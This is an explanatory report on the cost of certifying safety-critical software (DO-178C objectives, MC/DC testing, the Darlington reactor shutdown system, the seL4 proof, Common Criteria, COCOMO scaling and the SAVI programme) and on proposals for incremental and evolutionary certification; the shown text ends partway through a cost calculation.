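# The cost of certifying safety-critical software, and incremental and evolutionary certification

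## What certification is, and why complex systems strain it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Examples include the software that controls aircraft, train signals, nuclear reactor shutdowns and medical devices. Certification is the formal acceptance, by a regulator or an assessor the regulator has authorised, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. An organisation usually needs it before putting safety-critical software into service. The organisation seeking certification, called the applicant, must supply the evidence, such as test results, reviews, analyses, mathematical proofs and records of operation.

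The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treats software as "guilty until proven innocent", so the developer must convince the regulator, who can refuse certification without finding a fault. According to Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the developer's case has the same basic parts in every industry: claims about safety, evidence about the system or how people built it, and an argument that the evidence justifies the claims. The argument must hold even when parts of the system fail or its surroundings behave abnormally.

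### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Civil aviation has the best-documented certification process. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. When a manufacturer submits a new or modified aircraft type, the authority first consults with the manufacturer to establish which regulations and special conditions apply. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a plan for how the development work will satisfy these requirements.

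Engineers assess safety as they design the system. They ask what happens if each function stops, does the wrong thing, or does something nobody intended (the last two are often worse than the first), and they change the design to remove hazards or make them rarer. They then assess each change in the same way. In Rushby's example, an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires in the cargo hold reduces the fire hazard, but the engineers must also ask how that system could fail and what new hazards it introduces.

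The FAA leaves much of the oversight to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves and the manufacturers employ. They review the software work at set stages. Rushby writes that the FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, not software or single onboard systems by themselves, because experience has shown that hazards often come from interactions between systems that people assumed were separate. In one incident, false signals about the thrust reversers caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during takeoff.

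### Levels and objectives

For the software, nearly every applicant follows DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. DO-178C is not law, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way of showing compliance while allowing others. But an applicant who chooses it has to satisfy every objective that applies and produce the records to show it.

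The assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be, determines how many objectives apply. The safety assessment sets this level before the software work begins.

| Level | Worst failure condition | What it means | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing; usually deaths and loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
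| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded or distressed to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in workload | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a slight rise in workload | no figure | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety | no figure | 0 |

The objective counts match those in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools. The increase from 62 objectives at Level C to 69 at Level B can also be checked against *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that went through DO-178C objective by objective. It found that Level B adds seven objectives: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether engineers can verify the requirements and code, and one on test coverage. Older papers, including Rushby's,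 give 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D, which are the counts from the previous edition, DO-178B. Summaries also differ on how many objectives someone other than the software's author must check. Rapita Systems lists 33 at Level A, while another common count is 30, and the same difference of three appears at every level down to D.

An objective is a result, such as "the executable code complies with the high-level requirements". DO-178C describes activities that would achieve each result, but Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may propose others. At Level D, the applicant shows, roughly, that the software requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft's designers asked for, and that the running program meets them. Level C adds objectives for the work between the requirements and the running program, which includes detailed low-level requirements, the software's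 architecture, and the source code. It also requires tests that together execute every statement. At Level B, the tests must also make each decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Every branch ends in documents. The claim that the code complies with its high-level requirements rests on test cases and procedures, test results, and trace data that link each requirement to its tests. A change to the program can put any of these out of date, which is partly why even small changes are expensive.

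### What the evidence is worth

Rushby gives the arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion figure in the table. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100 conditions. If no such failure is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each condition may occur at most about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours.

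But nothing in the list of objectives measures a failure rate. They concern correctness, and a higher level simply demands more evidence of it. Why should more evidence of correctness mean rarer failure? Rushby builds on an idea of Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood: treat the claim as one about perfection, meaning that the software will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software does not fail, so

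P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

Regulators in different industries focus on different factors. In nuclear protection, they assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and ask for enough random testing to show that the probability of imperfect software failing is below about 10⁻³ per demand. In aviation, they assume imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so certification depends entirely on showing that the software is unlikely to be imperfect.

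Rushby doubts that the burden is met. From incidents involving software, he puts the real failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the heavy testing of whole systems, for which applicants take no credit under DO-178B, accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, then Level A work yields a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴. He offers this as a rough estimate. The record of airborne software was very good when he wrote, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but nobody could tell how much the DO-178B objectives had contributed to it. The National Research Council committee suspected that much of the benefit came from the industry's safety culture. This uncertainty makes it hard to know which evidence could be dropped to make certification cheaper.

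### Following a standard, or arguing a case

Certification under DO-178C is standards-based. Some standards prescribe the methods developers must use, while DO-178C specifies the results and leaves the methods fairly open. In both cases, the applicant shows compliance, but the people who wrote the standard do not state their reasons why compliance should make a system safe.

The alternative is to require the applicant to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Holloway and Graydon leave words like "compelling" and "valid" out of their definition because a safety case can be bad. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes licence conditions for British nuclear operators that require a safety case and set high-level goals instead of detailed prescriptions. However,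 the principles that British nuclear assessors apply to computer-based safety systems also call for compliance with appropriate standards, so the two approaches overlap in practice.

Standards record an industry's experience and set a minimum for everyone's work, but they change slowly, and a standard that fits most systems may require useless work on a particular system while missing the danger specific to it. A safety case can fit the system exactly, and Rushby thinks it could cost less for that reason, but its quality depends on the few people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

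Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the safety case implicit in DO-178C. It argues that if the requirements contain everything safety needs, then software that meets them is safe. The argument therefore depends entirely on a separate process to get the requirements right and assign the software the right level. Software wrongly assigned level D has to meet only 26 objectives when it should meet 71. Rushby's reading of incident reports also suggests that this process is where problems arise, since he traced essentially all flight software failures to poor requirements and none to programming errors. Holloway and Graydon often found no reason in the text why a particular set of objectives should be sufficient, so they had to write that satisfying them is sufficient.

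Such gaps matter for re-certification, the renewed acceptance that a certified system needs after a change. To keep old evidence, an engineer has to know which claim it supports and whether the change has affected that claim. For example, Rushby identifies three purposes that coverage testing at Level A may serve: thorough tests, very detailed requirements, and the discovery of code that no requirement explains. An engineer could easily mistake a cheaper technique that served only the first purpose for an equivalent, and so lose the other two.

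### The claim about large, complex systems

*Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) contains a much-quoted argument for changing how certification works. It sets out ten research questions for software engineering, the eighth of which is how to regulate and certify "coalitions of systems". It also claims in passing that certification is increasingly expensive, that it may cost more than development for some safety-critical systems, and that its cost will keep rising as systems become larger and more complex.

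They give no figures or reference for any of these claims. The wording also changed before the article appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2012. As published, *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* calls certification merely "expensive" and says its cost "can" exceed that of development, where the earlier draft had "may". The claims deserve consideration as the judgements of eight academics, several of them specialists in safety-critical systems, but not as measurements.

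A coalition of systems is made up of systems with independent owners and no common design authority. The owners cooperate because it suits them, sometimes reluctantly, and they may be rivals. Sommerville and colleagues give an example from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Investigators traced the trigger to a single sale of $4.1 billion in futures contracts. Trading programs at many competing firms reacted to the sale and then to one another. No bug in any one program caused the crash. Each firm guarded its own software and could change it without telling anyone.

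They write that certification as practised today is "almost certainly impossible" for coalitions. They do not argue the point in that passage, but the rest of the paper gives reasons, and the aircraft process above shows how each one applies. Certification needs an applicant, but no one controls a coalition. It also needs requirements to check against, and a coalition has no definitive specification. The evidence describes a particular version of the system, while the members of a coalition alter or replace their parts at will. The FAA deals with unforeseen interactions by examining the complete aircraft, but this fails when the interactions arise only in use and depend on what the other members are doing.

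Sommerville and colleagues call that last difficulty inherent complexity. They distinguish it from epistemic complexity, where the relationships between parts are stable and knowable in principle but too numerous for anyone to grasp. The FAA's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers only epistemic complexity. It defines a system as complex when people cannot easily understand its operation or failures without analytical methods. Better analysis helps with epistemic complexity, but much less with a coalition whose behaviour nobody can work out beforehand.

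The paper treats two problems as one. Certifying a large system with a single owner costs too much, and a coalition has no one to apply for certification. Sommerville and colleagues propose research into "incremental and evolutionary certification" for both, so that certification requirements do not curtail the deployment of critical systems. It is easy to see how this could reduce costs but much harder to see how it would help coalitions, because cheaper evidence would still leave them without an applicant. Some real systems fall between these two cases. Rushby notes that under the American air traffic plan NextGen, aircraft would increasingly manage their own separation through algorithms spread over several aircraft and the ground, so the safety of one aircraft would come to depend partly on software aboard another.

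Sommerville and colleagues add that the problem is social as well as technical, since societies have to decide what level of certification is socially and legally acceptable. Aviation has already made such a choice. According to Rushby, European guidance also derives the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident rates. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused a tenth of these. Dividing that tenth among a hundred failure conditions gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The calculation assumes that new aircraft are safe enough if they are at least as safe as the old ones, which is a social judgment rather than an engineering one.

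### Modular, incremental and evolutionary certification

Proposals to make the cost of approval scale with the size of a change often use three terms. Modular certification means building the safety argument from separate parts that match parts of the system and have stated interfaces, so that an engineer can replace one part without reopening the rest. Incremental certification means accepting a system in stages, or re-examining only what a change affects. Evolutionary certification means carrying arguments and evidence forward through successive versions of a system, whereas the usual practice is to rebuild them.

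Authors use these terms differently, and the meanings overlap. Sommerville and colleagues define neither of their two terms. For the incremental kind they cite 2010 work by Ge and colleagues, which could be either of two papers in their bibliography, one on developing software and its safety argument together in iterations, the other on analysing failures with a tool for probabilistic models. Rushby prefers "compositional" for what others call modular, and he sets stricter requirements for it. Adding a component must leave the established properties of the others intact, the properties of the whole must follow from those of the parts alone, and swapping in a better component must never make the whole worse. These requirements must hold even when something has failed. He calls a compositional approach "antithetical to current certification practices", but thinks it is worth developing.

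This report examines whether certification costs more than development, and for which systems. It also examines whether the cost grows with the size of the software, and if so whether it grows faster than the software does, and why a change of a few lines can cost nearly as much as the first approval. It then covers remedies, including partitions (protected shares of a computer's memory and time that other programs cannot disturb), modular safety cases, credit for safe operation, and changes that a regulator approves in advance. For each remedy, it considers whether anyone has measured a saving on a real system, and whether the method would have caught the dangers that regulators missed when they looked only at what had changed.

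## What certification costs compared with development

Sommerville and colleagues gave no figures for their claim that certification can cost more than development. The claim is hard to test because the two activities overlap. Any competent team tests its software and reviews its code, and a regulator may later ask to see the results. Whether that work is counted as development or certification can change the ratio of the two costs severalfold.

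### The work behind a certificate

Much of the work is record-keeping by skilled engineers, who have to keep the links between requirements, code and tests correct while all three change. At the higher assurance levels, the applicant also pays two people to understand the same software because of the independent checks.

Tools can do part of this work, but an applicant who relies on a tool's output without checking it must first give evidence that the tool works. Aviation standards call this tool qualification. A code generator needs far more evidence than a test tool, because it could introduce a fault into the airborne software, while a test tool could at worst miss one.

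Audits add to the cost, partly because auditors differ in what they ask for. In one survey cited by the National Research Council, 76% of respondents said that approving authorities were inconsistent with one another, and only 7% thought there was ample guidance. An applicant who cannot predict what an auditor will accept either produces too much evidence or risks a second round of auditing. During the audits, the product earns no revenue, and engineers have to stay available to answer the auditor's questions.

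### A coverage example

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. For example, a program might deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers when "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the pilot has commanded it, B that the left wheels carry weight, and C that the right wheels do.

A single test that makes the expression true may be enough for Level C. Level B takes two tests, one for each result, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A takes four:

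| Test | A | B | C | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A can decide the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, 11 tests usually suffice for MC/DC, while every combination would take 1,024.

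The extra tests can catch mistakes that Level B testing misses. Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the reversers deploy only when both sets of wheels carry weight. A Level B tester who tried all three conditions true and then all three false would see the expected result both times, but test 1 would expose the error. If the programmer had instead written "B or C, but not both", the program would pass all four tests, yet the reversers would stay shut on every normal landing. A tester working from the requirements would surely have tried a normal landing. For this reason, DO-178C has applicants derive their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to check how thorough they are.

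Four tests cost little to run, but a gap left by the requirements-based tests is expensive to resolve. If C did not determine the outcome in any test, an engineer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there, and then correct every document that depends on the answer. In the survey that the National Research Council cites, 75% of respondents called the cost and time of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. On its benefits, 59% said that it rarely revealed errors and 12% that it never did.

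The Council's committee also cites a comparison of software certified to Levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in the remaining defects, many of them serious. MC/DC is the main difference between the two levels, so the committee inferred that it added little, at least as those projects had practised it. The survey, though, is weak evidence about avionics costs, because it measured opinion, and an opinion such as "nearly prohibitive" can't be converted into a share of a project's budget.

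### Three measures of cost

The narrowest measure of certification cost includes only the fees that the authority or an authorised assessor charges. A broader measure adds the cost of evidence, such as tests and documents, that the applicant produced only because certification required it. The broadest also adds the cost of delay, such as interest on money already spent, lost sales and idle staff.

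Fees alone are a poor guide because the applicant does most of the work. The second measure is the fairest test of the claim, but it requires guessing what the team would have done without a regulator. The third can be much larger than the other two, and it depends heavily on what else is waiting for the software.

### The Darlington shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, provides figures for the second and third measures. Each of its four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Ontario Hydro, the utility, chose to put the shutdown logic entirely in software, which was initially predicted to save C$1 million. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, reconstructed what happened next from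 interviews with the utility, the developer (AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government), the regulator and two consultants.

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle in 1982. It had far fewer staff than the utility and the developer and normally only audited their processes, so its costs were probably a small part of the total cost. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers had not always followed their plan, and the Board complained that coding had begun before the specification was issued. By 1987 it was warning that the software could delay the station's licence.

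That year the Board engaged David Parnas, a computer scientist, who concluded that nobody could review the software properly in its existing form and recommended restructuring it. Ontario Hydro refused, because its engineers thought that code with a good history was safer than new code. In January 1989 Parnas proposed resolving the disagreement with a walk-through of the existing code based on mathematical documents.

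One group rewrote the English requirements as tables in mathematical notation. A second group read the code and tabulated what each routine did. A third compared the two sets of tables by hand, module by module. The groups had no specialised tools and made the tables in Microsoft Excel. At one point 25 to 30 people worked on the verification, and a consultant hired for six weeks stayed for nearly ten months. The walk-throughs took an estimated 35 person-years, and the specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders.

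Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the shutdown computers at about C$16 million, including hardware, and attribute 25% of that to verification. By the second measure, certification cost about C$4 million and everything else about C$12 million. Because the C$12 million includes hardware, the ratio of certification cost to development cost must have been higher for the software alone. But verification would have cost more than development only if the software had cost less than C$4 million to write.

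Including the cost of delay reverses the result. Problems with the shutdown system held up the licence by at least two to three months, and perhaps by as much as a year. Each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, so the delay cost at least C$40–60 million, several times the price of the whole computer system, and perhaps as much as C$240 million.

Some of that interest might have been due anyway, since Parnas pointed out that vibration and bearing trouble had also delayed the station. The interest was on the whole power station, not just its shutdown computers. If the same software, with the same 35 person-years of checking, had gone into a product that cost little to delay, certification would have cost about a third as much as everything else.

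The people involved disagreed about how much of the C$4 million was a cost of certification. Ontario Hydro and AECL believed that their software was already of appropriate quality and that they needed the mathematics only for the licence, which would make the whole sum a certification cost. Parnas thought that rewriting the software first would have shortened the verification. Craigen and colleagues attribute most of the verification cost to proving things by hand and learning a new technique, and they think automation would have saved money. If they and Parnas are right, the utility could have spent less by doing the work earlier.

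The inspection found faults. According to Parnas, it uncovered a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The utility and AECL maintained that nobody had discovered a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues partly agree with Parnas, concluding that the developers changed the code in a few places where safety was at issue.

In its letter of 23 February 1990, the Board accepted the software only "for the present", called it unsuitable in the longer term and asked for a redesign, to begin once there was an appropriate standard to follow. Afterwards some managers were wary even of changes that made economic and technical sense, because they feared uncontrollable licensing costs. Sommerville and colleagues worried that certification would keep useful systems out of service in this way.

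### What a proof costs

Checking cost less than the rest of the system at Darlington, but proving seL4 correct took far more effort than developing it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, produced a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. About nine of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, but the 11 spent on the proof of seL4 itself were still five times the development effort.

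The ratio is so high partly because the kernel took little effort to write. An experienced team at Karlsruhe wrote Pistachio, a comparable kernel without a proof, in about six person-years, and the seL4 proof took a little under twice that. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the seL4 team's blog, makes a similar comparison and finds that seL4 with its proof cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio. Klein and colleagues also expect that they could prove a new kernel of this kind in six person-years, with about two more for design and code, so the proof would still take three times as much effort as the program.

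Person-years are a safer comparison than the team's dollar figures. An earlier paper, Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, puts the verification at about $700 a line, counting all 25 person-years, including exploratory work that the team later dropped, and the kernel's own proof at under $350. The 2014 paper gives $362 a line for design, code and proof together, on almost the same total effort. These figures agree only if a person-year cost around $250,000 in the first paper and around $140,000 in the second.

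All these numbers come from people who argue that proof is affordable, which gives them a reason to keep the totals low. The ratio of five to one is therefore unlikely to be an exaggeration. It does not measure the cost of a certificate, because the proof was a research project and a regulator would have wanted other evidence too. The figures also leave out the work of updating the proof when the code changes, and the cost per line may not be the same for a larger program.

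Costs per line also depend on how lines are counted. When Craigen and colleagues asked for the size of Darlington's first shutdown system, they received a count of about 22,100 lines, of which only about 2,500 were executable and the rest were comments. The cost per line for that system could differ almost ninefold depending on which count an author chose.

### Security evaluations

The seL4 team compares its costs with those of evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Security differs from safety, but the procedure is similar to safety certification. The vendor supplies documents and the product, an accredited laboratory examines them, and a government body validates the laboratory's findings. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

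An often-quoted rule of thumb is that EAL6 certification costs $1,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that at this rate a program of seL4's size would cost about $8.7 million. The rule is poorly sourced. Klein takes it from a 2004 conference paper on software-defined radio. An earlier paper by the seL4 team gave the figure as $10,000 a line, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo".

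Heiser (2021) states in *Verification and seL4* that the $1,000 a line covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification together, so the rule does not separate development from certification. A rough split is possible using a standard estimating tool, which gives four person-years for a conventionally engineered kernel of this size with no assurance, or about $64 a line at the rates in the 2014 paper. High assurance would then multiply the cost about fifteenfold. However, one conference paper is limited evidence for this estimate, and Klein concedes that comparing the seL4 proof with a Common Criteria evaluation is not entirely fair, because verification is only one part of certification.

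Most commercial products go no higher than EAL4. The National Research Council reports that the EAL4 evaluation of Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and ended roughly three years after the product's release. The cost was surely still a small fraction of what Microsoft spent developing the operating system.

This spending is easy to classify under the second measure. Vendors typically hire a contractor to go through the source code and any existing documents, and then write the documents and tests that the evaluators want. Few vendors would pay for this work if they weren't seeking a certificate. Its benefit is also doubtful. Microsoft developed Windows Server 2003 with threat modelling and automated code analysis, and before its evaluation it had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of its predecessor, which had been evaluated.

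Fees depend on the product as well as the level. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the vendor and the laboratory negotiate the price. The cost rises when vendors ask for an evaluation of features that agencies may not need. It can fall when a small number of modules perform all the security functions, because the laboratory may then examine less of the product. Officials told GAO that nearly all evaluated products had flaws, with an average of two or three fixes per product.

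For these vendors, the main risk of delay is obsolescence. *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (Route Fifty, 2006) quoted a Cisco director who said that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Government agencies often found that only older versions had completed the process. Vendors can still sell the new version to other customers while they wait, but Ontario Hydro had no such option with an unlicensed reactor.

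### What device makers report

Medical device manufacturers have reported much higher shares. For *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed more than 200 American companies. Taking a low- to moderate-risk device from concept to clearance cost an average of about $31 million, including about $24 million for activities that depended on or related to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For higher-risk devices, the figures were about $94 million and $75 million. At face value, these figures mean that regulation cost more than three times as much as everything else.

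These are lobbying figures from a survey supported by trade associations for device makers and venture capital investors. The companies that answered had an interest in lighter regulation. The FDA-related share includes clinical work, some of which a responsible company would do even without a regulator. It also covers whole devices, so it doesn't isolate the cost of certifying software.

Figures from finished products can also understate the cost of certification, because they leave out projects that failed because certification cost too much. The National Academies' *Summary of Closing Session* reports that participants in a workshop on certifying software suggested studying such projects. They also warned that a standard too weakly connected to its goal can raise the cost of software without making it more dependable.

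### The case that high integrity is cheap

A calculation by O. Benediktsson, of the University of Iceland, suggests the opposite. It uses IEC 61508, a general standard that grades electronic safety systems from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) reports that software at SIL 3, where a failure could kill someone, takes about 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software. But it also reports that organisations with mature, well-controlled processes need so much less effort that their SIL 3 software costs no more than an immature organisation's software with no safety role.

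Benediktsson derived the numbers from COCOMO, a formula that estimates effort from a program's size and ratings of the product and team. The numbers are therefore predictions, and nobody measured them by building the same system at two integrity levels.

The comparison also changes both the organisation's maturity and the kind of software. A mature organisation would save just as much on ordinary software, so SIL 3 still costs it 1.7 times as much. Ganssle partly makes this point by joking that a dysfunctional company could improve its processes and produce the same bad software for half the price. Better processes are a good reason to expect lower costs, but the safety work still adds to them.

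Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, compare IEC 61508 with a standard that rates the maturity of development processes from 0 to 5. They propose that developers need at least a 3 for SIL 3 and a 4 for SIL 4, though they call these two pairings postulates. A company that starts below those ratings has to pay to improve its processes before it gets the savings.

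Even so, the factor of 1.7 counts against Sommerville and colleagues. It means that the extra work for SIL 3 adds 70% to the cost of ordinary development, which is a heavy burden but less than the cost of development itself. The estimate leaves out fees and delay. Researchers have not settled the matter since. Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011), in *Safe Software*, found no consensus on how to achieve safety assurance cost-effectively.

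### When certification costs more than development

On the second measure, the claim is most likely to hold for a small program that needs very strong evidence. A few skilled people can write such a program quickly, so the evidence doesn't have to cost much to exceed the cost of development. seL4 fits this description, though no regulator required its proof. The claim looks wrong for a large commercial product certified at a modest level, such as Windows 2000, and doubtful for typical industrial safety software if the COCOMO estimate is even roughly right.

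On the third measure, software of any size can qualify if something expensive cannot start without it. The amount then depends on the value of the reactor, aircraft or railway line, and on how long the regulator takes to be satisfied. Cheaper evidence reduces that amount only to the extent that it is also ready sooner. Eliminating the whole verification bill would have saved Ontario Hydro C$4 million, while getting the licence one month earlier would have saved C$20 million. These figures fit the conclusion of Archinoff and Brown, who worked on the Darlington licence, that developers and regulators need an agreed standard for the software and that the ground rules for licensing must not change while the design is under way.

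## Why the cost grows with the size of the system

Some of the work behind a certificate grows in proportion to the amount of code. Code review does, because people read at a fairly steady speed. In an example on CMCrossroads, a website for software practitioners, inspecting 10,000 lines at 240 lines per meeting takes about 42 meetings. Each meeting takes about 17 hours of work, including preparation and follow-up, so the whole inspection takes about 708 hours. At the same rate, 20,000 lines would take twice as long. Unit testing, which exercises one routine at a time, grows in the same way. So does structural coverage, because a decision with three conditions needs four tests for MC/DC regardless of the program's length.

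Some of the work grows no faster than the code, but integration, the search for dangerous interactions, and mathematical proof can grow faster. A large system can therefore cost more per line than a small one.

### A formula for development effort

COCOMO, the formula behind Benediktsson's estimates, has the form

effort = A × size^E × multipliers.

Size is in thousands of lines and effort in person-months. A is a constant, and the multipliers adjust for the product and the team. Doubling the size doubles the effort when E is 1, but multiplies it by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, when E is 1.2. With E at 1.2, a program ten times as long takes about 16 times the effort, or nearly 60% more per line.

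The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives two main reasons why the exponent E usually exceeds 1. Larger teams spend more of their time communicating, and each part of a larger product has interfaces that somebody must design, test and maintain. Small projects, however, can become cheaper per line as they grow, because fixed start-up costs, such as setting up tools, are spread over more lines.

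E depends on five ratings: how familiar the product is, how rigid its requirements are, how thoroughly the team settles the architecture and the main risks early, how well the parties cooperate, and how mature the organisation's processes are. E is 0.91 with the best ratings and 1.226 with the worst. For 100,000 lines, the formula gives 194 person-months with the best ratings and 832 with the worst. For a million lines, it gives about 1,600 and 14,000.

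Certified software gets a poor rating for rigidity almost by definition, since it has to conform fully to its stated requirements. But according to the manual, managers can control architecture, cooperation and process maturity. A project with the worst ratings for familiarity and rigidity and the best for the other three would have an E of about 1.02, so its effort would grow almost in proportion to its size. Humphrey (2006), in *Systems of Systems*, similarly blames the failures of large developments almost entirely on project management, and argues that the usual methods do not scale up. If he is right, organisations could avoid much of the extra cost of size, though few have done so.

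COCOMO II, which the Center calibrated on 161 projects, models the cost of development, not certification, so it provides limited evidence about the claim by Sommerville and colleagues. If certification had the same exponent as development, the ratio of the two costs would stay the same as systems grew. Larger systems would be more likely to cost more to certify than to develop only if certification had the higher exponent.

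The formula also predicts calendar time, which matters when something as expensive as the Darlington reactors is held up by the software. An average project of 100,000 lines takes about 30 months with 20 people. Extending the calculation gives nearly six years for a million lines and about ten for four million. IDA, an American defence research institute, likewise warns that the software alone can take a decade for a system with only a few million lines.

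### Interactions between parts

A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 20 make 190, and 100 make 4,950, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Some hazards arise only when three parts interact, and 100 parts make 161,700 possible groups of three. In hazard analysis, the work of finding how each function could fail therefore grows with the number of functions, while the work of finding which failures could combine can grow much faster. Testing the whole system covers only some of the combinations, and it cannot establish very low failure rates.

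Nobody examines every pair, because two parts need examining together only if one can affect the other. The architecture largely determines which pairs those are. Suppose engineers divide 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and each group communicates with the others only through a single interface. There are then 450 pairs of parts inside the groups and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of 495, a tenth of the 4,950 possible pairs of parts. This reduction is valid only if the groups cannot affect one another in any other way. Somebody has to produce evidence of that, some of which partitions can supply.

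Parts that work individually can still interact harmfully. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Wrage and Hansson, 2010) describes a demonstration in which engineers modelled an aircraft's computers, playing the roles of manufacturer and suppliers. A pilot's command had to pass through flight guidance and reach the control surface within 25 milliseconds. The early model predicted 46 milliseconds, and the figure rose to 185 once the suppliers had added details of their own tasks. One task that ran too seldom accounted for 100 of those milliseconds, even though every task met its own deadline. Without the combined model, the engineers would have discovered the delay only when they assembled the real system.

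### Errors found late

Feiler and his colleagues worked at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The demonstration was part of SAVI, an aerospace industry programme whose members included Boeing, Airbus and the FAA. SAVI aimed to find integration errors in models before anyone built the parts. It gave two reasons: aircraft software keeps growing, and errors found late are expensive.

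In a longer report of the same name, Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009) estimate that the amount of code on an aircraft had doubled every four years since the mid-1990s and would reach 27 million lines, at a cost of more than $10 billion. Ward (2012), in *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*, gives the line counts behind this growth curve, including 400,000 for the Airbus A310, 800,000 for the A320, 2 million for the A330 and A340, and 4 million for the Boeing 777. The Airbus counts come from a 1991 conference paper and the Boeing counts from a private email. The projected curve in Ward's chart stops at 27 million lines because the programme assumed that nobody could afford more.

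The $10 billion comes from COCOMO II, so it isn't independent evidence that cost grows as COCOMO predicts. According to *About SAVI*, a page by AVSI, which runs the programme, the F-35 fighter has about 175 times as much code as the F-16 and took an estimated 300 times the development effort. AVSI calls this exponential growth, but the two ratios imply an E of only about 1.10, or roughly 70% more effort per line. Cost models can also be badly wrong about organisations that work differently from those in their data. According to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, NASA's model predicted that the Falcon 9 rocket would cost $3.977 billion to develop, more than ten times what SpaceX spent.

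The 2009 report states that developers introduce 70% of faults early in a project, but 80% are found only at integration testing or later, when a repair costs at least 16 times as much. Ward's slides trace these numbers to a 2002 study for the American standards institute NIST and two software engineering textbooks, one from 1981. The figures are for software in general, and SAVI did not measure them on aircraft. AVSI's *SAVI Motivation* puts the increase in repair cost at a factor of 16 to 100, but Feiler, in a 2018 episode of SEI Podcasts, put it at 300 to 1,000 for faults found at system integration.

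The programme's best-known result is a saving of 26.1% on a system of 27 million lines. Four inputs reproduce it:

saving = total cost × share spent on rework × share of rework caused by requirements errors × share of those errors caught early

$2.39 billion ≈ $9.18 billion × 0.50 × 0.79 × 0.66

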